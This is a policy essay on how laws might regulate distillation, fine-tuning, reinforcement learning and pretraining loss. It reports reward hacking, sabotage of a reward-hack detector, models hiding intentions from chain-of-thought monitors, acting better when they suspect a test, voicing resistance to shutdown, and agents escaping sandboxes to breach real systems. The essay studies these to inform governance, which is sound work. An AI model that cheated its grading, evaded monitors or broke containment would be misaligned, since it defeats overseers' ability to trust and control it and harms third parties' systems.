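New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models directly in a bill it passed in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million.

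This is close to Pistillo and Villalobos's teacher-based rule, with a minimum size added. They estimate that 10^26 operations cost around $100 million, and at that price $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24. The clause therefore covered student models with as little as a twentieth of the compute the main definition required.

The bill defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model (the teacher), or its output, to train a smaller one (the student) with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This excluded a student as large as its teacher, and one that acquired a single dangerous skill without matching the teacher in general. The teacher also had to meet the bill's main definition, so a model distilled from a student was exempt. The word "supervised" made it unclear whether the clause covered reinforcement learning in which the teacher only scored the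 student's attempts.

The clause would have affected fewer companies than its wording suggests. Duties fell only on "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. Any company that had trained a model under the main definition met that test automatically, but one that only distilled models would have had to produce many of them to qualify. In practice, the clause would mostly have required the largest developers to include the cheaper versions of their own models in their safety plans.

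The distillation clause was later repealed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That criticism fits the distillation clause poorly, since it was one of the more specific parts of the bill. The amending bill, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the whole article, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the distillation route is gone.

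Under the amended text, a distilled model is a frontier model only if its own total exceeds 10^26 operations. That total includes fine-tuning and "other material modifications" of an earlier model, but a distilled model with new weights isn't obviously a modification of its teacher. Fine-tuning may raise the opposite problem, since someone who slightly adjusts an open model already over the threshold could be said to have trained a frontier model. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune such models to check whether the law covers them. New York has no equivalent of the one-third test to settle that question.

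### Small changes with broad effects

The one-third test and the 15 percent proposal both use the share of compute to estimate how much a model has changed. It is reasonable to expect a very large modification to have significant effects, but less reasonable to assume that a small one usually won't.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and an assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 percent.

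The team saw a weaker version of the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For this model, the fine-tuning's share of compute can be estimated. If each example was 500 tokens long, which is a guess, one pass through the data took 3 million tokens. Alibaba reports training the model on more than 5.5 trillion tokens of mostly code-related data, on top of the general pretraining it inherited. The fine-tuning would then have used less than a millionth of the original compute. To reach the EU's threshold, a modifier would have needed at least 600,000 times as much.

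A control experiment poses an even bigger problem for a compute test. The team trained another copy of GPT-4o on similar insecure code, but this time the user explained that the code was for a computer security class. That copy gave almost no misaligned answers. The two runs used nearly the same code but differed in what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. They were also about the same size, so no compute threshold could have separated them.

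A duty to test every modified model would do better, but it could still miss problems. In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger. The broad misalignment then appeared with the trigger and almost vanished without it, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have passed the model.

Researchers altered these models on purpose, so the results don't show that companies' ordinary fine-tuning produces the same behaviour, and a hostile answer in a chat is not the same as a harmful act. The fine-tuned model also hadn't become more capable. A compute threshold is meant to track capability, so it is a little unfair to fault it for missing a change in behaviour. But the Commission says its test also tracks changes in systemic risk, and the criticism does apply to that claim.

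Later work made the effect look more general and easier to reverse. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with data such as bad medical advice, at rates of up to 40 percent, and in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, traced it largely to internal patterns associated with villainous characters, and restored normal behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. Repairing a model can take as little fine-tuning as damaging it, so a rule that made every small change burdensome would also discourage repairs.

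Distillation has a related problem because a model can pick up another model's trait from data that doesn't mention it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain number sequence and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before fine-tuning.

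The team then used a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They filtered its number sequences as before and also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions nearly 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for students of ordinary teachers.

The main condition is that the teacher and student start from the same or very similar weights. The trait generally didn't pass between unrelated models. The paper also proves, for a simplified case, that if the two begin with identical weights, a small enough step of imitating the teacher moves the student towards it, whatever the data are about. The numbers therefore carry slight statistical traces that only a closely related model picks up, rather than a message that a reader could find.

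Two data sets of the same size that look equally harmless and took equal computation to generate can therefore have different effects, which a compute test would miss. New York's clause wouldn't have helped, because the student in these experiments was the same size as its teacher. A record of which model wrote the data and which model the student started from would be more informative than the size of the data or the computation used to generate it.

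It is not known how often this happens in commercial models. Developers do train models on the outputs of closely related models, so the condition isn't unusual, but the experiments used simple traits and narrow data. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that the transfer depends mostly on a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have written different things. The transfer was also fragile, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

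Compute share is still a reasonable basis for deciding who must document a heavily retrained model, but a poor one for deciding whether a modified model needs new safety tests. For testing, a regulator could start from the original model's status. Anyone who releases a changed version of a systemic-risk model would have to record which models it was built from and run a short standard set of tests, however little compute the change took. Tens of thousands of variants of a single model family are online, so these tests would have to be inexpensive. The original developer or the site hosting the variants is better placed to run them than a hobbyist.

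## Reinforcement learning as a separate category

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns a high score, including behaviour nobody planned. When Schuett raised concerns about faulty rewards in 2019, they were largely theoretical for language models. Researchers have since tested these concerns on commercial models, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their reinforcement learning.

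### How a flawed reward teaches cheating

Once a scorer has rated each rollout, or attempt at a task, the training software adjusts the weights roughly as follows:

change in weights ∝ (score − average score) × direction that makes the attempt more likely

Suppose the model makes 100 attempts at a coding task, and a set of tests scores each one. It solves the problem in 20 attempts, fails in 75, and in the other 5 makes the tests stop early and report success. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.25. Training reinforces each passing attempt with a weight of 0.75, its score minus the average. The 5 attempts that tampered with the tests get the same weight as the 20 real solutions because the formula uses only the score.

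A harder task makes this worse. If the model never solves the problem but finds the trick 5 times, the average reward falls to 0.05. Each attempt that uses the trick then gets a push of 0.95, and no honest attempt gets a positive push. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the developer intended.

Developers can fix the scorer once they notice the trick. OpenAI recommends using AI agents and human reviewers to find faulty training tasks, and adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. That helps with known tricks, but a capable model may find one the reviewers missed.

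Rollouts can also do harm during training. A model that practises mathematics without tools only produces text, but one that practises with a web browser can affect other people's computers before anyone has tested the finished model. Rules for reinforcement learning might therefore cover what a model learns or what it does while learning, and these two kinds of rule would need different wording.

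### Evidence that the method changes behaviour

The most direct evidence on learned behaviour comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025). The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, mostly by training it on documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where they knew cheating was possible.

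The model learned to cheat on code, and at about the same time its results worsened on unrelated tests. When asked to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the program 12 percent of the time. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its answers. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but some misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

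The researchers had made cheating easy to learn, so these rates don't show how often commercial training has the same effect. Outsiders also can't repeat the experiment exactly, because the tasks are private.

Another result complicates the case for regulating the method. When the training prompt stated that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases, but its wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. The runs with and without this statement used the same method and tasks, so a law that classified them as reinforcement learning would have treated them identically, although one produced a much more misaligned model.

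Reinforcement learning isn't necessary for the effect either. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on about 1,000 examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing a text with the words a grader was looking for. The model then expressed a wish to rule and to resist being shut down. Reinforcement learning does differ from this kind of fine-tuning in that the model can discover how to cheat without anyone having written examples of it.

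Reinforcement learning may also make safety tests less reliable. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Over one OpenAI reinforcement learning run, the share of test cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The team also found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested. A model could therefore do well on a test late in training partly because it recognises the test.

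This was a single run, and the measure counts only suspicions that the model wrote down. The result doesn't show that the same amount of another kind of training would have left awareness unchanged, but it gives regulators a reason to ask for tests at several points in a run. In its guidelines, OpenAI says developers should track whether models recognise tests and should set levels that would stop a run.

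OpenAI's 2026 models show how much the result can vary between systems. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which a model faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests, and its successor Astra never did. OpenAI credits several changes, including more careful grading during reinforcement learning and work at the pretraining stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. Astra might also have recognised the test as a trap.

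The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse than Astra at telling users honestly what it had done and at staying within its task. OpenAI cancelled its release but hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The company presumably thinks later training can correct these problems. This supports retesting a model after each major reinforcement learning run, even when its base model hasn't changed.

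### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

In July 2026, before these pauses, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic then found its models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the fullest account of the company's summer pauses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports an earlier pause, and IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) covers the one in September. Anthropic described its own in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

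| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 20 July | New kinds of failure during limited internal use | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | Limited access, after new tests and monitoring |
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face attack | Frontier inference in research clusters, if a run could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet | A restricted way to run code fairly soon; other work case by case |
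| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Hugging Face attack and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models "intended for deployment" | Product work, most deployment and most research |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Same | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations, under stricter controls |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Followed the discovery of its own breaches | "Higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments, for several weeks, and external cyber evaluations | By implication, training in other environments |
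| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | An agent in a training run reached a public chatbot | Training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use (defined broadly)", for its most capable models | By its wording, work without tools and work on weaker models |

The account of what continued in August comes from eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. The cause of that pause is less clear than the table suggests. OpenAI's post lists the attack as one of two reasons for slowing down, but *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company told reporters its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically.

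Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic announced its own pause twelve days later.

None of these categories was meant as a legal definition, and most would need a lot of work to become one. Axios called the training paused in August "deployment-focused", while OpenAI wrote of models intended for deployment. On 1 September OpenAI described the same pause as covering "certain frontier training" and did not mention reinforcement learning. A company under a legal order would have to know whether it could still fine-tune those models, and these descriptions don't make that clear.

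"Intended for deployment" would also be a poor legal test because the company decides what it intends. The test would miss a research model that nobody plans to sell, even if that model is better at hacking than the commercial ones. "Largest planned run" doesn't work across an industry either, because it would stop one run at every company, even those whose largest run is small, and a developer could avoid the rule by splitting a big run in two.

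Anthropic's category bases risk on the environment, which fits the mechanism better, but it is hard to define which environments are high-risk. A law could list features such as running code, reaching a network or practising attacks. If it uses only the term "higher-risk", the developer decides which environments qualify.

### A category based on tools

In September OpenAI paused work based on what a model could do while running. The pause covered training, evaluation and inference if the model had tools. As worded, it excluded reinforcement learning runs in which the model only produced text. IANS reports that the training run that led to the pause already penalised the kind of behaviour that occurred, so the penalty hadn't been enough to prevent it.

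OpenAI's monitoring rules had been changing in the same direction. Before the summer, the company mainly monitored frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal use of its models, which it considered the riskiest work. It didn't monitor every evaluation or training run that used tools, and the Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation. OpenAI then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. From 7 August, it also required monitoring for all of Astra's inference with tools.

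The phrase "defined broadly" would still cause trouble in a statute, because a calculator is a tool, and so is a program that searches a fixed set of documents. A narrow definition that counted only live internet access would miss a model that breaks out of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to contain it. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that when OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems in the autumn, the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet.

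OpenAI's July wording was better for this purpose because it covered runs that could execute code as well as runs with tools that could access the internet. A regulator could check for those features in the system's settings. Lawmakers would also need a capability test for the model, or the category would include a hobbyist's coding assistant.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, this time without internet access for frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. A ban on live internet access during training is much easier to write into law than a ban on dangerous reinforcement learning. It would apply to every training method, and developers could still let models practise on copies of websites. But it wouldn't cover evaluations or everyday use inside the company unless the law named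 them.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI did single out reinforcement learning in a proposal on 28 September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hoped this documentation would eventually amount to a safety case.

Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's proposal applies the argument earlier, during training, when the system is still changing. Others had already suggested using safety cases during development, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defined development to include design, training, fine-tuning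 and adding safeguards, with no special rule for reinforcement learning.

The guidelines ask developers to argue that their training discourages misaligned behaviour, that containment will hold if this fails, and that monitoring will catch what gets through. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent, which the training team would have to answer. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run.

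If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovered a new security flaw that undermined the argument, a plan for pausing all affected runs would take effect. Developers would keep tamper-proof records of what their agents did, and after a serious incident they would publish their findings. 卜 reports that OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice internally.

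Legislators could fairly easily copy the dissent, the records, the automatic pause and the duty to disclose, but a duty to prove that a run is safe would be much harder to write. OpenAI says it can't yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities can appear as models improve. A law that demanded that standard now might amount to a ban on frontier runs, while one that accepted any structured document might do little. thezvi considers the guidelines a large improvement but doubts that a list of known dangers could establish safety for a sufficiently advanced system. thezvi would also count an attempted violation as an incident even when safeguards stop it.

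A law would also have to define "frontier reinforcement learning run". The K2 Team's separate training in five fields could count as one run or five. "Continuing" is unclear too, since developers stop and restart training for ordinary technical reasons. A workable rule might require one safety case for a planned series of runs and an update whenever the developer adds tools, changes the reward substantially or starts from a more capable model.

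The proposal also covers less than OpenAI's September pause did. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) had described a wider system, with one safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI sorts these safeguards by stage and access, and reinforcement learning is one activity in the research stage.

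Outside reviewers are now trying to check part of such an argument. In November OpenAI gave four organisations access to some of its internal resources. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will spend four months examining claims that include "Training did not incentivize subversion". That claim is specific enough to test against training data and saved versions of the model. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo can't reach a firm answer even with this access, a legal requirement to prove the same claim would be premature.

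### Hiding the reasoning from the grader

OpenAI's models produce a chain of thought, or working text, before answering or acting. Monitors check this text for signs of cheating, but the automated graders that set the reward aren't supposed to have access to it. A very exact rule could require this separation.

Under the formula given earlier, if a grader lowers the score when the reasoning mentions cheating, training favours attempts that don't mention it, including attempts that cheat anyway. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) observed this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. When they heavily penalised suspicious reasoning, the model learned to hide its intentions and often kept cheating.

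A law could prohibit developers from adjusting a model's weights using any score that depends on the model's chain of thought. Technique-specific wording suits this rule because it is narrow enough that a developer can tell from its own software whether it complies, and because the reason for the rule applies specifically to training on scores.

Even so, companies may break it by accident. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a post on a community site and a weak source, reports that in May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some training runs had included the chain of thought in the reward, contrary to its policy. The affected models reportedly showed no clear loss of monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour. A sensible law would require automatic checks and prompt reporting, and reserve heavy penalties for deliberate breaches.

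thezvi's list of OpenAI's headings includes "Prevent training on chain-of-thought". Read literally, this would also forbid fine-tuning on written reasoning, a common way to teach a model to solve problems step by step. A rule about graders would permit that practice, but it would also allow a developer to fine-tune a model on reasoning selected because it looked innocent.

The rule would also miss a model that becomes hard to read for other reasons. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its models' architecture so that they can think for longer before producing each token of the chain of thought. This may leave less of the reasoning in the text, whatever the grader sees. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that three safety researchers, since dismissed, had warned inside OpenAI that new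 designs could make its systems harder to understand or control. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute.

A requirement that the finished model remain monitorable would cover both causes. OpenAI has proposed that the criteria for passing the first of its industry-wide limits focus on this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). But regulators would need an agreed measure of monitorability and a minimum level, while the rule about graders could take effect without either.

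### Where reinforcement learning begins

Reinforcement learning setups differ in what scores the model's attempts and where those attempts take place. The scorer may be a person, a model trained to predict people's preferences, or a program that checks an answer. The attempts may be plain text, code run in a sandbox, or actions on a live website. A legal subcategory based on the scorer would help with rules about faulty rewards, while one based on the environment would help with rules about containment. The algorithm that updates the weights matters less, since any of the common ones can be used with or without tools.

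**Preference tuning** trains a model on graded pairs of answers, as Tülu's developers did. Reinforcement learning from such preferences typically tries to maximise

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

where β controls how strongly training discourages large changes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can pursue the same objective by training directly on stored pairs, without a separate reward model and without new rollouts. A definition based on the objective would include this method, but one based on rollouts would not. It shares some of the risk of rewarding the wrong thing, but training on stored pairs gives the model no chance to attack anything.

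**Training on filtered outputs** is even closer to reinforcement learning. A developer has a model make 100 attempts, keeps the 20 that pass a test, and fine-tunes the model on those. If reinforcement learning scores the passing attempts 1 and the rest 0, and doesn't subtract the average score, its first update changes the weights in exactly the same direction as fine-tuning on the 20. The methods diverge once reinforcement learning uses new attempts, but a developer that generates and filters new attempts every day largely removes that difference.

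The functional definition suggested earlier covers training that adjusts a model's weights according to scores given to its own outputs. It would include filtering if the law counted keeping or rejecting an output as a score. It might then also cover a small company that fine-tunes a chatbot on the answers its customers liked. If another model wrote the outputs, the same filtering and fine-tuning would be distillation and fall outside the definition, even though the filter could still reward cheating.

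**Reinforcement learning data in pretraining** creates the opposite problem, because a category limited to reinforcement learning would start too late to cover it. The agent records in the K2 Team's mid-training were text for the model to predict. No score changed the weights at that point, although scores might have decided which records the team kept. Such data can still matter, since the documents about cheating in Anthropic's experiment helped prepare the model to cheat later.

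### The environment, the reward and the tools

The best argument against a reinforcement learning category is that the method is present in many harmless cases and absent from some of the worst. Comparing activities by what they do makes this easier to see:

| Activity | Scores affect the weights | Model can act beyond producing text |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics, without tools | Yes | No |
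| Reinforcement learning on code in a sandbox | Yes | Yes, and it may escape |
| Preference tuning on stored pairs | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning on filtered outputs | Through selection | Only while generating attempts with tools |
| Pretraining on old agent records | Not directly | No |
| A hacking evaluation such as ExploitGym | No | Yes, and it may escape |
| Internal use of a coding agent | No | Yes |

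Containment and monitoring duties should depend on whether a model can act on other computers, as shown in the last column. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation and the September breach during a training run, but the model could act on other computers in both cases. A law limited to reinforcement learning would have covered only the September run.

Duties about rewards should follow the middle column. Anthropic has committed to review a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for serious conflicts with the principles it publishes for its Claude models. A similar legal duty could require developers to check for rewards that encourage cheating, whether or not preference tuning counts as reinforcement learning. Reviewers would still miss some faults, and a sample might omit the one bad environment that shapes a model's behaviour.

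Supporters of a separate category can reply that "reinforcement learning" is a familiar term and easier to put in a notice than a description of rewards and access. This is a fair argument for asking companies to report their large reinforcement learning runs, but a weaker one for imposing expensive duties. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute it monitors, and a developer has little reason to add that much compute for a model practising algebra without tools.

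## Limits on pretraining alone

Jakub Pachocki has proposed limiting how well a model may predict text before reinforcement learning starts. This limit would apply earlier than rules about rewards and tools, which take effect once a base model exists. Unlike most ideas for technique-specific limits, this one comes with data. OpenAI published loss figures for its own models on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic replied with its own on 4 December, so we can check which past models a limit would have stopped.

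### How to calculate pretraining loss

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining loss measures how low those probabilities were for the tokens that actually came next, in text the model never trained on:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity", Pachocki's term, is another name for the loss.

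Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the correct tokens in a three-token text. The logarithms are about −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22, which average about −0.77, so the loss is 0.77. The perplexity is about 2.15, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, its reported loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47 percent. Pachocki thinks small differences in loss like this explain most of the progress in AI.

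### Why Pachocki wants a limit

In the post OpenAI published, Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, since a system that predicts data well can also store it in less space. He thinks this stage creates a model's abilities in latent form, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw them out. He accepts that newer methods blur the line between the stages but believes the distinction still holds.

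His evidence is the abilities that appeared as the loss fell. At about 0.99, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. At about 0.91, GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning, which led OpenAI to train later models specifically to reason. Major advances in hacking and mathematics came below 0.8, and after OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, its systems began solving open mathematical problems one after another. Nobody knew beforehand which ability would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further surprises between 0.68 and 0.70, along with models that more often recognise when someone is testing them.

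He also worries about speed. AI systems already help design OpenAI's newest models, and he thinks research on pretraining could produce a run of discoveries like the one in mathematics as soon as 2027. Research on monitoring probably wouldn't keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before passing it, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

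The link between loss and new abilities is the weakest part of this argument. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but points out that nearly everything about these models improves over time, so the fall in loss may not have caused the jump. thezvi also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying that no one had predicted where on the scale each ability would appear. The lack of such predictions is a reason to be careful about 0.68, but it also means developers have little basis for choosing 0.70 over 0.65.

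Rule-makers may not have long to choose. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the newer rate, or nearly a year and a half at the older one. The newer rate rests on only a few models, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the change could come from how OpenAI measured the loss. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI used a fairly small amount of test data.

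Pachocki concedes that perplexity has weaknesses as a measure of progress. Developers use different test sets and training data, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. And it leaves out progress made after pretraining, most notably from chain-of-thought reasoning, which makes a model far more capable without reducing its perplexity.

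The remaining weakness is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and as models approach it, each small improvement represents a bigger gain in ability. If the floor for OpenAI's test data were 0.30, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 13 percent of the error that a better model could still remove. If the floor were 0.60, the same step would remove more than a third. Limits set at equal intervals of loss could therefore allow larger and larger gains in ability.

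Partly for these reasons, Pachocki asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". PYMNTS notes that he did not specify an initial limit or a date. A limit on loss alone is narrower than his proposal, but it is the part he explained and the part that drew most of the criticism.

### The models that a loss limit would stop

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes OpenAI's data and agrees that the industry must avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as the basis for a limit.

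To show why, he compared past models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The table gives his figures as 机器之心 reported them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
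| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Anthropic measures loss on different data and in different units, so the Claude losses can't be compared with OpenAI's. But the pattern is the same within each company. OpenAI raised the score by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 while the loss hardly changed, and Anthropic raised it by more than 10 points across three Sonnet models while the loss stayed the same to three decimal places. For comparison, Anthropic's strongest unreleased model in November scored 6.9 points more than its strongest released one.

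GPT-4.5 is a difficult case for Pachocki. Any limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped it but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

Pachocki can fairly answer this comparison by pointing out that GPT-4.5 came out without the reasoning training that produced o1 and o3. At its release in February 2025, The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet* quoted OpenAI's documentation, which called GPT-4.5 the company's largest model but said it brought no new frontier capabilities. Compared with GPT-4o, which also lacked reasoning training, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss and scored 10 points higher, as his theory predicts. If pretraining creates latent ability, GPT-4.5 was the stronger base,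 and a cautious regulator might have wanted to stop it before anyone trained it to reason.

GPT-4o and o3 are a harder case because their pretraining losses differ by 0.002. No practical limit on loss could have allowed one and stopped the other, although they were 22 points apart. A limit of 0.90 agreed in 2023 would have let OpenAI build o1 and o3. thezvi similarly observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

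The scores come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't fully check them. Its index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and isn't directly comparable with the public one, according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*. But the public index supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Around then, reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning.

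In 2026 the two measures diverged in the opposite direction. The loss of OpenAI's models started falling about seven times faster, but their capability scores didn't speed up to match. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a suggestion from METR researchers that models differ in how much they gain from generating more tokens. Loss measures each prediction separately, while many benchmarks let a model write at length before answering, so a model could improve much more on one than on the other. This is still a hypothesis, and METR describes the note proposing it as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research.

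This history also gives lawmakers a reason to keep pretraining within the scope of AI laws. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, January 2025) warned that these laws largely assumed models would improve through bigger pretraining runs, just as evidence grew that this approach was reaching its limits. Caputo was right about the assumption, but a law rewritten in 2025 to cover only reasoning and reinforcement learning would have missed the sharp improvement in pretraining a year later.

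### Making the loss look worse

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily manipulate the figure. Companies normally want good benchmark results, but a loss limit would give them a reason to make their base models look bad, which they could do without making worse products.

机器之心 lists several of his examples. Developers usually reduce the learning rate near the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could change that schedule to get a higher measured loss and make up the difference later. It could add a second training objective that competes with next-token prediction. It could switch to text diffusion, in which a model refines a rough draft of a whole passage instead of predicting one token at a time, so the usual formula no longer applies directly. It could also let the format of the test text drift from that of its training data.

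All of this can happen without deliberate cheating, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, and a company under a limit would have little reason to prefer the choices that produce one. Lowering a capability score would hurt the company more, because it would have to make the product worse or lie about the results, and an auditor has a better chance of catching a lie.

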